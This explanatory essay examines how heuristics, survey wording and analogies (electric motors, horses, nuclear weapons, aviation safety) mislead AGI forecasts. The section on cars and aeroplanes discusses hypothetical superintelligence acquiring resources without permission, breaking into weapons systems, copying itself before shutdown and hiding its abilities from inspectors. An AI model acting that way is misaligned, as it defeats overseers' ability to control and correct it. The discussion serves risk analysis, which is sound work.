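# Heuristics and intuitions that mislead people about artificial general intelligence

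## What makes a heuristic misleading, and how can anyone tell before AGI exists?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. People have argued for decades about when it might arrive, what it would do and whether anyone could control it, relying largely on the mental shortcuts that serve them in the rest of life. Psychologists have studied such shortcuts since the 1970s. In the last two decades, a few authors have applied the findings to AI, often to explain why other people worry about it too much or too little.

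Definitions of AGI differ in how much they demand. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) requires general capabilities above those of the average human in nearly all domains. Whether AGI still lies in the future depends on the definition. Cybernews defined it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. When it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). A small online poll can't measure the views of the whole field, but it shows that some researchers would reject the phrase "before AGI exists". Transformative AI is a separate notion, defined by effects on society comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whether or not the system is general.

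A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. Good fielders catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting their running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. This brings them to where the ball comes down, even though they cannot work out its path from speed, spin and wind as they run. The rule works very well for catching, but it would be useless to a spectator who wanted to bet on the landing point, because it never predicts one. A heuristic misleads when someone uses it in conditions where answering the easy question no longer helps with the hard one.

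An intuition is a judgement that seems true without conscious inference, and it often comes from a heuristic that the person did not notice using. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, like the error of a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning. If the readings scattered around the true weight instead, the scale would be noisy but not biased.

### When intuition earns trust

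Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, set out when to trust it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders who made sound decisions within seconds, and Kahneman was known for his experiments on error. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough that the cues a person notices reliably predict what happens next, and if the person has had long practice there with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics decades ahead meet neither, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned against using confidence to judge whether an intuition is sound, since a groundless hunch can feel as certain as a good one.

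Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has spent much of his career defending heuristics, argues that a heuristic works well wherever the environment has the structure it exploits. When data are scarce and conditions are unstable, a rule that uses one or two cues can forecast better than an elaborate model, because the elaborate model also fits chance features of past cases. This is a real argument for judging AGI by simple rules, since there is almost no data on AGI. But to know that a rule fits an environment, someone must have tried it there or somewhere similar, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over what counts as similar.

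By Kahneman and Klein's standard, intuitions about AGI have little to support them, because nobody has seen AGI arrive repeatedly and learned which signs come first. AI researchers do get quick feedback on narrower matters, such as whether a training run works. This may well give them good intuitions about next month's model, but it gives them no practice in predicting when an event decades away will happen. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) likewise note that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote of judgements about AI's future that "there are no established methods of making them well".

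Intuitions about AI are also suspect because of how people categorise things. *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse* (Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues, 2021) starts from folk theories, the untaught expectations people use to predict other people, living things and inanimate objects. Each category brings automatic inferences, such as that an agent has wants or that a tool stays where its owner puts it. AI systems look like artefacts but behave like agents, and human evolution supplied no category for that combination. People therefore treat a robot sometimes as a tool and sometimes as an animal or a child, and draw the wrong inferences each time. Most of the evidence concerns robots that resemble living things, such as robot dogs that onlookers are upset to see kicked, and it is more informative about sympathy than about forecasts. Novelty also doesn't guarantee error,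 and Laakasuo and colleagues think that education could build a better category.

The other reviews have a similar limit. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that errors found in well-known laboratory studies, such as those on estimating frequencies or judging stories, would also distort thinking about catastrophes. Roy-Stang and Davies extend his list and apply it to advanced AI. They chose their biases for perceived relevance, from a literature that names more than 200, and propose studies to test whether the biases work as predicted in this setting. Such studies are needed because the same bias often predicts errors in both directions. The availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever comes easily to mind, should make people overrate the danger of AI after a film about killer robots, but it should also make them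 underrate the risk of extinction, which nobody can remember happening. Unless someone measures which effect is larger, people can't tell from the heuristic alone whether to revise an estimate up or down.

### Four tests that need no outcome

Roy-Stang and Davies treat a cognitive bias as a reliable distortion relative to some aspect of objective reality. A psychologist who studies estimates of river lengths can check them against the actual lengths. Most questions about AGI have no known answer to check against yet, so a critic who calls a forecast biased is usually comparing it with another forecast. Four other tests can be used instead, each of which identifies something that would be a fault however AGI turned out.

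The plainest sign of a misleading heuristic is that a person's own answers contradict each other. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 has made a mistake that anyone can identify now. Another sign is that a person's answer changes when the same event is described in different words, because part of the answer then came from the wording. Insensitivity to evidence is also a fault, since an estimate that would have been the same if the last five years of research had gone quite differently carries no information about AI. Finally, a heuristic that has failed on related questions with known answers deserves less trust on open ones.

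A person can pass all four tests and still be wrong. The list excludes motives because showing that a belief comes from fear, the hope of profit or a taste for science fiction does not refute it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best material for the first two tests comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those it reached. AI Impacts expected wording to affect the answers, so it gave randomly chosen subsets of respondents different versions of many questions.

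Two of the questions are about machines outperforming people at every task or occupation. "High-level machine intelligence" exists once machines, with no human help, can do every task better and at lower cost than people. "Full automation of labor" exists once machines could be built to do every occupation better and at lower cost than the people who now work in it. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Both standards are more demanding than the definition of AGI above because they include physical work and a cost condition.

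Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. People often call these years medians, though neither is the answer of the middle respondent. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey.

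| Answers given in | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is in the wrong direction. If an occupation consists of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The chance of automating all occupations by a given year should therefore be at least as large as the chance of automating all tasks by that year.

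However, individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations. Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should have held similar opinions, so the gap between their answers shows how differently a typical researcher would have answered the other question. The gap is therefore evidence that answers depend on wording, and it shows incoherence only in the group's answers taken together.

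The difference in wording may matter. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they list several possibilities. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or considered adoption despite the instruction not to. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the occupations question had also first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates, in which case the later date could be the better-considered one.

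The assumption that science continues undisturbed cannot explain much of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, among respondents who had to state the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. If a typical respondent held both views, and they differed only because of possible disruption, the chance for occupations would be at least 30% multiplied by the chance that science continues undisturbed. To keep that product down to 2%, the respondent would have to think an undisturbed twenty years only about 7% likely. The calculation is rough, because the medians come from two groups, but few researchers can be that pessimistic about science.

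The format of the answers is a cleaner case of dependence on wording. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year in which the probability of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probability of the same event, defined the same way, by certain fixed years. Those who named years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) objected that no statistical analysis supported the earlier evidence for such an effect, from the 2016 survey, and that nobody could say which format was more accurate. The effect recurred in the same direction in 2022 and 2023, the second time with nearly eight times as many respondents as in 2016, but it is still unknown which format is more accurate.

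Format may matter even more for very small probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on its methods mentions an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave chances of extinction nearly six orders of magnitude lower than others had. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys and wrote the *FAQ*, says that as far as she knows the effect has appeared only once, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones.

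Answers to Grace's own questions about extinction varied less with wording, but they were still inconsistent. In 2023 AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. A second group was asked the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added, and its median was also 5%. A third group was asked only about cases caused by human inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. Grace treats the similarity of these answers as a sign of robustness, and they do consistently support the claim that the typical researcher sees a risk of at least a few per cent. But the third question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its probability should not be higher. Respondents may have been choosing between two round numbers, but the error makes the risk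 look higher, whereas the question about occupations produced later dates.

The survey published in September 2026 analyzed answers from 1,580 respondents, which AI Impacts had collected in December 2024. As the table shows, both dates moved closer and the gap shrank to 56 years, but AI Impacts still cannot explain the gap, according to Portfolio. The response rate fell to 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

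People who read about the surveys mostly see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2024 preprint, and seven reported either figure. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The sample is small, but anyone who relied on those six would have thought that experts expect full automation decades sooner than the whole survey implies. Definitions also change between sources. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap but says the earlier date is for machines that do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than every task, and under it the gap would hardly be surprising. Another survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used "human-level machine intelligence" for machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of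 economically relevant tasks, so its dates are not comparable with those of AI Impacts.

Adamczewski pools the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has only moderate confidence in the pooling, and he concedes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". The purist would have a point, because two incompatible answers show that at least one is wrong but not which one, and we have no more reason to believe a date halfway between them. Some evidence supports the earlier date. Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they entered it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from those estimates to a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for every task and far from the 93 they gave for every occupation. But the extrapolation assumes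 steady progress and covers one area at a time.

The surveys also offer some evidence about how forecasters respond to new developments. The expected date for machines to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The small change before 2022 does not prove that forecasters ignored evidence, since a forecast should stay the same while events go as expected. The later jump is harder to interpret. For the 32 specific tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, the expected dates moved closer by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved further away. The date for doing every task could still have moved much more, because it depends on the hardest tasks. The jump could also reflect a general change of mood that had little to do with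 any particular thing machines had learned to do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that, on questions already settled, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected them later.

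## When does an analogy with a past technology mislead?

Forecasters have no past arrival of AGI to study, so they often reason from the history of an earlier technology. People who think of electric motors in factories expect decades of slow change, while those who think of the atomic bomb expect a few years of secret work and then a shock. Others compare workers to the horses that tractors replaced, or AI to cars and aeroplanes, which engineers made safer after crashes. Each comparison is accurate in some respects, so listing similarities does not show which one to rely on.

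### How an analogical argument works

An analogical argument uses a familiar case, the source, to draw a conclusion about an unfamiliar one, the target. The reasoning is that the source resembles the target in some known ways and has a further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy that other planets might have inhabitants. Like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Earth supports life, so perhaps they do too.

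The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how the philosopher Mary Hesse wrote such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the columns, such as Earth and Mars both orbiting the Sun. Vertical relations hold within a column, such as the relation between a planet's warmth and its living things. Reid had many horizontal relations, but he could not say which features of the Earth made life possible. Hesse required that the shared features be causally linked to the predicted one in the source, and she rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to that link.

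The strength of an analogy depends on how the similarities bear on the conclusion, not just on how many there are. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold hinders life, so this extra similarity weakens the argument.

Hesse's causal requirement is too strict, however. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as its colour and crackling noise, and correctly predicted a thirteenth, that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the thirteenth property with the other twelve. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore allows other connections, such as a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. He requires a clear connection in the source between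 the shared features and the predicted one, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would rule it out.

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. Pointing out that a language model is nothing like a motor is therefore a poor objection to the electricity analogy. A good objection would identify something that delayed the benefits of motors but will not delay those of AI.

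Even a good analogy may only show that an idea deserves investigation. Benjamin Franklin listed similarities between lightning and electricity, then called for an experiment. Nobody can yet run a comparable experiment for AGI, so people are tempted to estimate an outcome's probability from an analogy that only shows the outcome is worth considering.

### Electric motors and the delay in productivity

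American businesses bought many computers in the 1980s, yet productivity grew slowly. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors had also been slow to raise productivity. According to David, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) put the share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

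The productivity gains also came late. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that total factor productivity (output relative to the capital and labour used) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause was probably something that most factories shared.

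David and Wright trace much of the delay to factory design. A steam engine drove long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Factory owners who bought motors often used them to turn sections of the same shafts, which left the building and the flow of work much as before. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, firms could build lighter, single-storey factories and place machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to replace it, and cheap power from central stations became widespread only after about 1914.

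Some of this applies to AI. Firms have built their procedures, job descriptions and lines of responsibility around human workers, and adding AI to them may achieve as little as adding a motor to an overhead shaft did. Other causes of the delay are weaker for AI, because it reaches firms through computers and networks they already own. Its users don't have to wait for a building to wear out, although its suppliers have to build data centres.

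A motor could not design a factory, and this may be the critical difference. An AGI could, by definition, do much of the cognitive work of reorganising a business, such as planning new procedures and writing software for them. Britain's experience gives some idea of how much this would matter. British industry electrified late but had caught up with American industry by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright explain that a follower can adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If they are right, some of the American delay was time spent discovering what a good electric factory looked like, and software that finds good designs could shorten that part.

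The British case also shows that a finished design does not guarantee rapid productivity growth. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright point to differences in management experience and in schooling, since American firms could hire many more workers with a secondary education. AGI might supply some of the missing skill, but somebody would still have to authorise the reorganisation, and in some industries legislators would have to change the law. AGI would probably shorten the delay, though nobody knows by how much.

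Surveys from 2026 show that AI use is widespread but mostly shallow. Estimates of the share of businesses using it range from under 20% to 86%, depending largely on who was surveyed and how. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, compared with 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

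The 86% comes from 2,473 former participants in a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, who are not typical of small firms. Only 18% of the AI users among them had fully integrated AI into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey found that 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

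The speed of AI adoption is easy to misread when a survey question changes. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the change, which implies that it reached a little under 10%. Under the new question, it was about 18% by the end of 2025. Anyone who misses the change will think that adoption almost doubled within months.

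American factories around 1910 made shallow use of electricity, with little measured gain. Firms' similar use of AI could be an early stage of adoption, but it could also mean that AI has little more to offer them, and the surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations. The surveys also cover systems that people mostly used as tools, so they provide little evidence about how quickly firms would adopt a system that could reorganise the work itself.

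David called his comparison of computers with electric motors illuminating, but warned that it had many limitations if people took it literally (*The Modern Productivity Paradox in a Not-Too Distant Mirror*, 1989). Ten years later, David and Wright wrote that the history could show it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity must follow or what path adoption would take. Likewise, small gains in AGI's first years would be weak evidence that its later gains will be small. But the fact that motors took forty years to change the economy does not mean AGI would, so the essay *AI as Normal Technology* needs further reasons for its forecast that AI will spread slowly. People who promise a boom because electricity eventually brought one are also reading too much into the history.

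### Past automation and the fate of horses

Machines took over most farm work and much factory work, yet people found other jobs and mass unemployment did not become permanent. Many people expect the same of AI. In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief instead compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

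Railways increased the demand for horses, because horses hauled the goods to and from the stations. In 1900 an observer could have cited decades of new machinery and growing numbers of horses as proof that machines were good for them. The record was accurate, but the growth depended on there being work that engines could not yet do cheaply.

Workers have benefited from automation in a similar way. A machine takes over some tasks in a job, the product becomes cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. In the United States, the number of bank tellers rose for years after cash machines spread, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more. Workers benefit this way only while there are necessary tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. AGI would, by definition, leave far fewer of those tasks, at least in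 cognitive work.

Economists have two replies, and the older is comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or give 20 lessons in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or give one lesson. Each lesson the machine gives means five fewer contracts, while each lesson the person gives means only one fewer. If there are too few machines to do everything, total output is highest when the machines draft contracts and people teach. People therefore have useful work even when machines outperform them at every task.

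Comparative advantage would leave people with something to do, but it protects their wages only while machine time stays expensive. In the same example, a school can get a lesson from the machine in a twentieth of an hour, so it will not pay a person more than a twentieth of the machine's hourly price for that lesson. If machine time is scarce and costs $1,000 an hour, the teacher can earn up to $50 an hour. If manufacturers build so many machines that the price falls to $20, the limit falls to $1. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something too, but their work came to be worth less than their feed.

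The other reply is that the work AI cannot do becomes a bottleneck. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and AI can do nine of them at almost no cost. One worker can now finish ten times as many products. Employment rises if customers buy more than ten times as many as before, and falls if they buy less than that. Either way, the remaining hour of human work limits how much the firm can produce, so it can command a high price.

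The bottleneck disappears if AI learns to do the tenth hour as well. Wages could therefore rise for years while AI automates the first nine-tenths of the work, then fall sharply when it automates the rest. Demand for horses followed a similar path, rising with the railway and falling with the tractor. How far demand for human labour would fall depends on what work AGI leaves undone. People would still do physical work until robots could do it cheaply, and some customers will pay for a human nurse or musician no matter what machines can do.

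Recent evidence is consistent with both comparisons. In the survey that @IT describes, more than 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected employment between 2023 and 2025. Executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the following three years, while a separate sample of American employees expected an increase of 0.5%. Among AI users in the Goldman Sachs programme, 84% reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some, according to The Tribune. These small effects fit the history of automation, but machines also did horses no harm for the first decades. Averages across whole firms can also hide losses in particular occupations.

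The comparison with horses shows that a long record of machines creating work can end, and that it would end if machines became cheaper than workers at nearly everything workers are paid to do. It does not show that people would share the horses' fate. Unlike horses, people can own machines and vote for a share of what the machines produce, so a collapse in the value of human labour need not leave them destitute, though it would leave them dependent on how societies distributed that output. The reassuring analogy with past machines that created work still holds for AI that leaves bottlenecks where people are needed, but that is not the kind of AI that people who fear AGI have in mind.

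### Nuclear weapons

Comparisons with nuclear weapons are mostly about how governments should control AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could cause global harm.

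That last similarity is easy to misuse. Physicists had reason to expect an enormous explosion from a nuclear chain reaction because they understood how much energy fission releases. There is no comparable reasoning for AGI, and the bomb's history is not evidence that AGI would be dangerous. Anyone who uses the analogy to decide how to control AGI is already assuming that AGI is dangerous, and that assumption needs separate support.

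The analogy does better on more specific questions. In one of the works in the review, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, despite its heavy security. He concludes that an AI project could not count on a long lead over its rivals and should not leave safety research until just before it succeeds. The ideas leaked because many people had to know them and a rival badly wanted them. Both conditions could easily hold for AGI, and a computer file is not obviously harder to steal than a bomb design.

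The proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, rests on a weaker analogy. IAEA inspectors can track uranium and plutonium because they are physical materials that nuclear weapons require, whereas software can be copied without anything going missing. Several authors therefore propose monitoring the advanced chips used to train AI systems. Inspectors could count these chips, and a few companies dominate their supply. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones would be harder to detect than nuclear material. And once a developer releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, other people can copy them. Controlling chips might limit who can train the largest systems, but it could not recall a system already in circulation.

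Hatz thinks that critics who list such differences overlook much of the analogy's value. She argues that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. The analogy also supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but because governments seriously considered it, similar ideas for AI are harder to dismiss as absurd.

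The argument about differences is right, but Hatz does not stress that a difference matters only if the feature missing from AI is what made the nuclear policy work. Some critics say that an agency for AI is unlikely because no event has produced agreement about AI's dangers the way the bombing of Hiroshima did about the dangers of nuclear weapons. They assume that governments would not have accepted nuclear controls without Hiroshima, which nobody can check by rerunning history. Lessons from differences therefore need as much causal evidence as lessons from similarities.

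The other uses deserve less weight as evidence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will launch a nuclear attack because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the computers a rival would need. The name makes the proposal easy to grasp, but the Cold War cannot show that it would be stable, because states would have to notice a rival's progress inside a data centre and stop it in time. Similarly, the Baruch Plan can show that a bold proposal once received a hearing, but not that one would succeed.

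Hatz's review included only works that draw on the nuclear case and make recommendations for AI. Authors who reject the comparison outright were less likely to qualify, so the size of the review does not prove that the analogy is useful. But the review does show which lessons apply best to AI. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and a state that trails in AI would have the same reason to reject a treaty that kept it behind. That lesson depends on rivalry between states, which has changed less than the technology.

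### Cars, aeroplanes and repair after accidents

Air travel became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal failed. They found that fatigue could tear a pressurised cabin apart, and later designers took account of it. Carmakers and regulators also learned a great deal from collisions. Some people expect societies to make AI safe in the same way, by correcting its failures as they appear.

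This kind of repair is possible only if enough people survive the accident to investigate it and can find the cause. Owners must also be able to withdraw or modify the other machines of the same type, as airlines could with the Comet, and the next model must resemble the last one closely enough for the lesson to apply. Most failures of present AI systems meet these conditions at least partly, which is why some of the works that Hatz reviews recommend AI incident reporting systems modelled on those in aviation and nuclear power. Finding the cause may be harder than it was with the Comet, since AI developers cannot fully explain how their models work.

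An AGI that escaped human control might not meet the other conditions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that if a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans in virtually every domain, does threaten human existence, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Repair after accidents requires a second chance, and aviation's record is not evidence that people would get one with such a system, because no air crash has ever threatened the people who would investigate it.

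Another argument is that humans would be able to prevent an AI disaster by intervening before it happened. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it from remarks by several critics of existential risk. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful malevolent computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a computer trying to wipe them out and turn it off, though he has since become more worried about AI. In their reconstruction, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints, each of which is an opportunity to intervene. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, grant it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.

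Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work. A superintelligence would also be better than humans at planning and persuasion, so it might acquire money and computers without permission, break into weapons systems, and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise in advance that a system was dangerous and agree not to build it. New abilities sometimes appear in AI models unexpectedly, and competition rewards developers who play down risks. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

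Simple arithmetic shows why both sides can find their position obvious. If each of five checkpoints has an 80% chance of stopping the danger, and the checkpoints fail independently, all five fail only once in 3,125 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the system hides its abilities so well that nobody sees a reason to intervene, the overall chance of failure is at least 5%, however many checkpoints there are. Aviation also has many layers of protection, but its inspectors don't have to worry that an aeroplane is deceiving them. Whether an AGI would try to mislead its inspectors depends on what it wanted, and some people approach that question with another analogy, between training and evolution.

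The reply by Swoboda and colleagues has weak points as well. It derives a long list of abilities from the definition of superintelligence, but an AGI that only matched human ability might have few of them. Such a system would still depend on people for electricity and chips, and its hacking attempts could fail. The refusal to pause in 2023 is also poor evidence of how companies would behave after a serious accident, since the Comet's operators, too, kept flying it until it crashed.

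The history of cars and aeroplanes gives reason to expect that people will correct many AI failures that they survive and can diagnose, including failures of an early AGI that remains under control. It does not guarantee that the worst failure will come after the ones people can learn from. The Checkpoints argument shows that a catastrophe would require a series of human decisions. Its conclusion is that humans can prevent the catastrophe, but people often fail to do things they can do.

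### How much does a comparison change people's minds?

These four analogies are a small selection. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists 55 in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and groups them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. They include comparisons to a brain, an alien, a parrot, a slave, a weapon and a pollutant. Maas collected them to show their range, so the list doesn't measure how often people use each one or how influential it is.

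Each comparison draws attention to different policies. Treating AI as a product suggests safety standards and liability, while treating it as a strategic asset suggests arms races and export controls. The choice of comparison can also matter in court. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the systems as collage tools that contain compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who measures every picture. The collage comparison favours the artists because copyright law restricts copying, but if the critics are right, the models don't contain the copies on which the artists' legal conclusion depends.

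Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable for a metaphor that only draws attention to something, but an analogy used to make a prediction can be wrong. In both cases it helps to ask, as he advises, which features of AI the comparison hides and what other comparisons the speaker could have chosen.

Evidence that metaphors change policy preferences comes largely from research outside AI. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on an invented city that described crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Readers of the beast version were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend policing and punishment. As Maas notes, most readers of the virus version also recommended law-and-order measures, so the metaphor changed only the size of the majority.

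Later experiments have produced conflicting results. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four experiments that added a version of the report with no metaphor, and they found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. Participants became more favourable to enforcement after reading any version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor again affected answers. The effect may be real but sensitive to how researchers measure it. None of these experiments tested comparisons for AI, and a single word in a report about an invented city is a much weaker influence than years of hearing AI compared with the atomic bomb.

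## Does AI belong in the same class as earlier technologies?

Instead of drawing an analogy to one past case, a forecaster can gather many cases and count how often each outcome occurred. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen could add up the time each step should take, or they could ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Psychologists call the second approach the outside view. It often gives the better forecast, because people who add up steps leave out delays they can't foresee. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, and if six out of ten took longer than three months, the base rate for taking that long is 60%.

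Forecasting from the record of similar cases works for a new kitchen because it clearly belongs with other kitchens. But forecasters have put AGI in classes with very different records: technologies such as electricity and the computer, unsolved problems in mathematics, and the appearance of humans among the other apes.

### One event, many classes

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but an Englishman with tuberculosis would reach opposite conclusions about living there depending on which one he used. Records of English patients with tuberculosis would help, but his age, occupation and family history could matter too. The class that matches him in every respect contains only him, so it has no past cases on which to base a prediction.

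In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that changing the definition of probability doesn't avoid this difficulty, because any theory meant to guide expectations has to say which features of a case count. He proposed treating every probability as relative to some description from the start. That removes the contradiction between Venn's two statistics, but the patient still has to decide which description to act on.

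The choice of reference class can change forecasts about AGI enormously. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) applied several classes to the question of whether AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. For AGI gaining control of the resources that humans now hold, the range was 5% to 60%. He considers this a case for concern that does not rest on speculation, though most of the classes do not make doom more likely than not. But the highest estimate for extinction is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so any single estimate mostly reflects the choice of class.

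### Laplace's rule after seventy years without AGI

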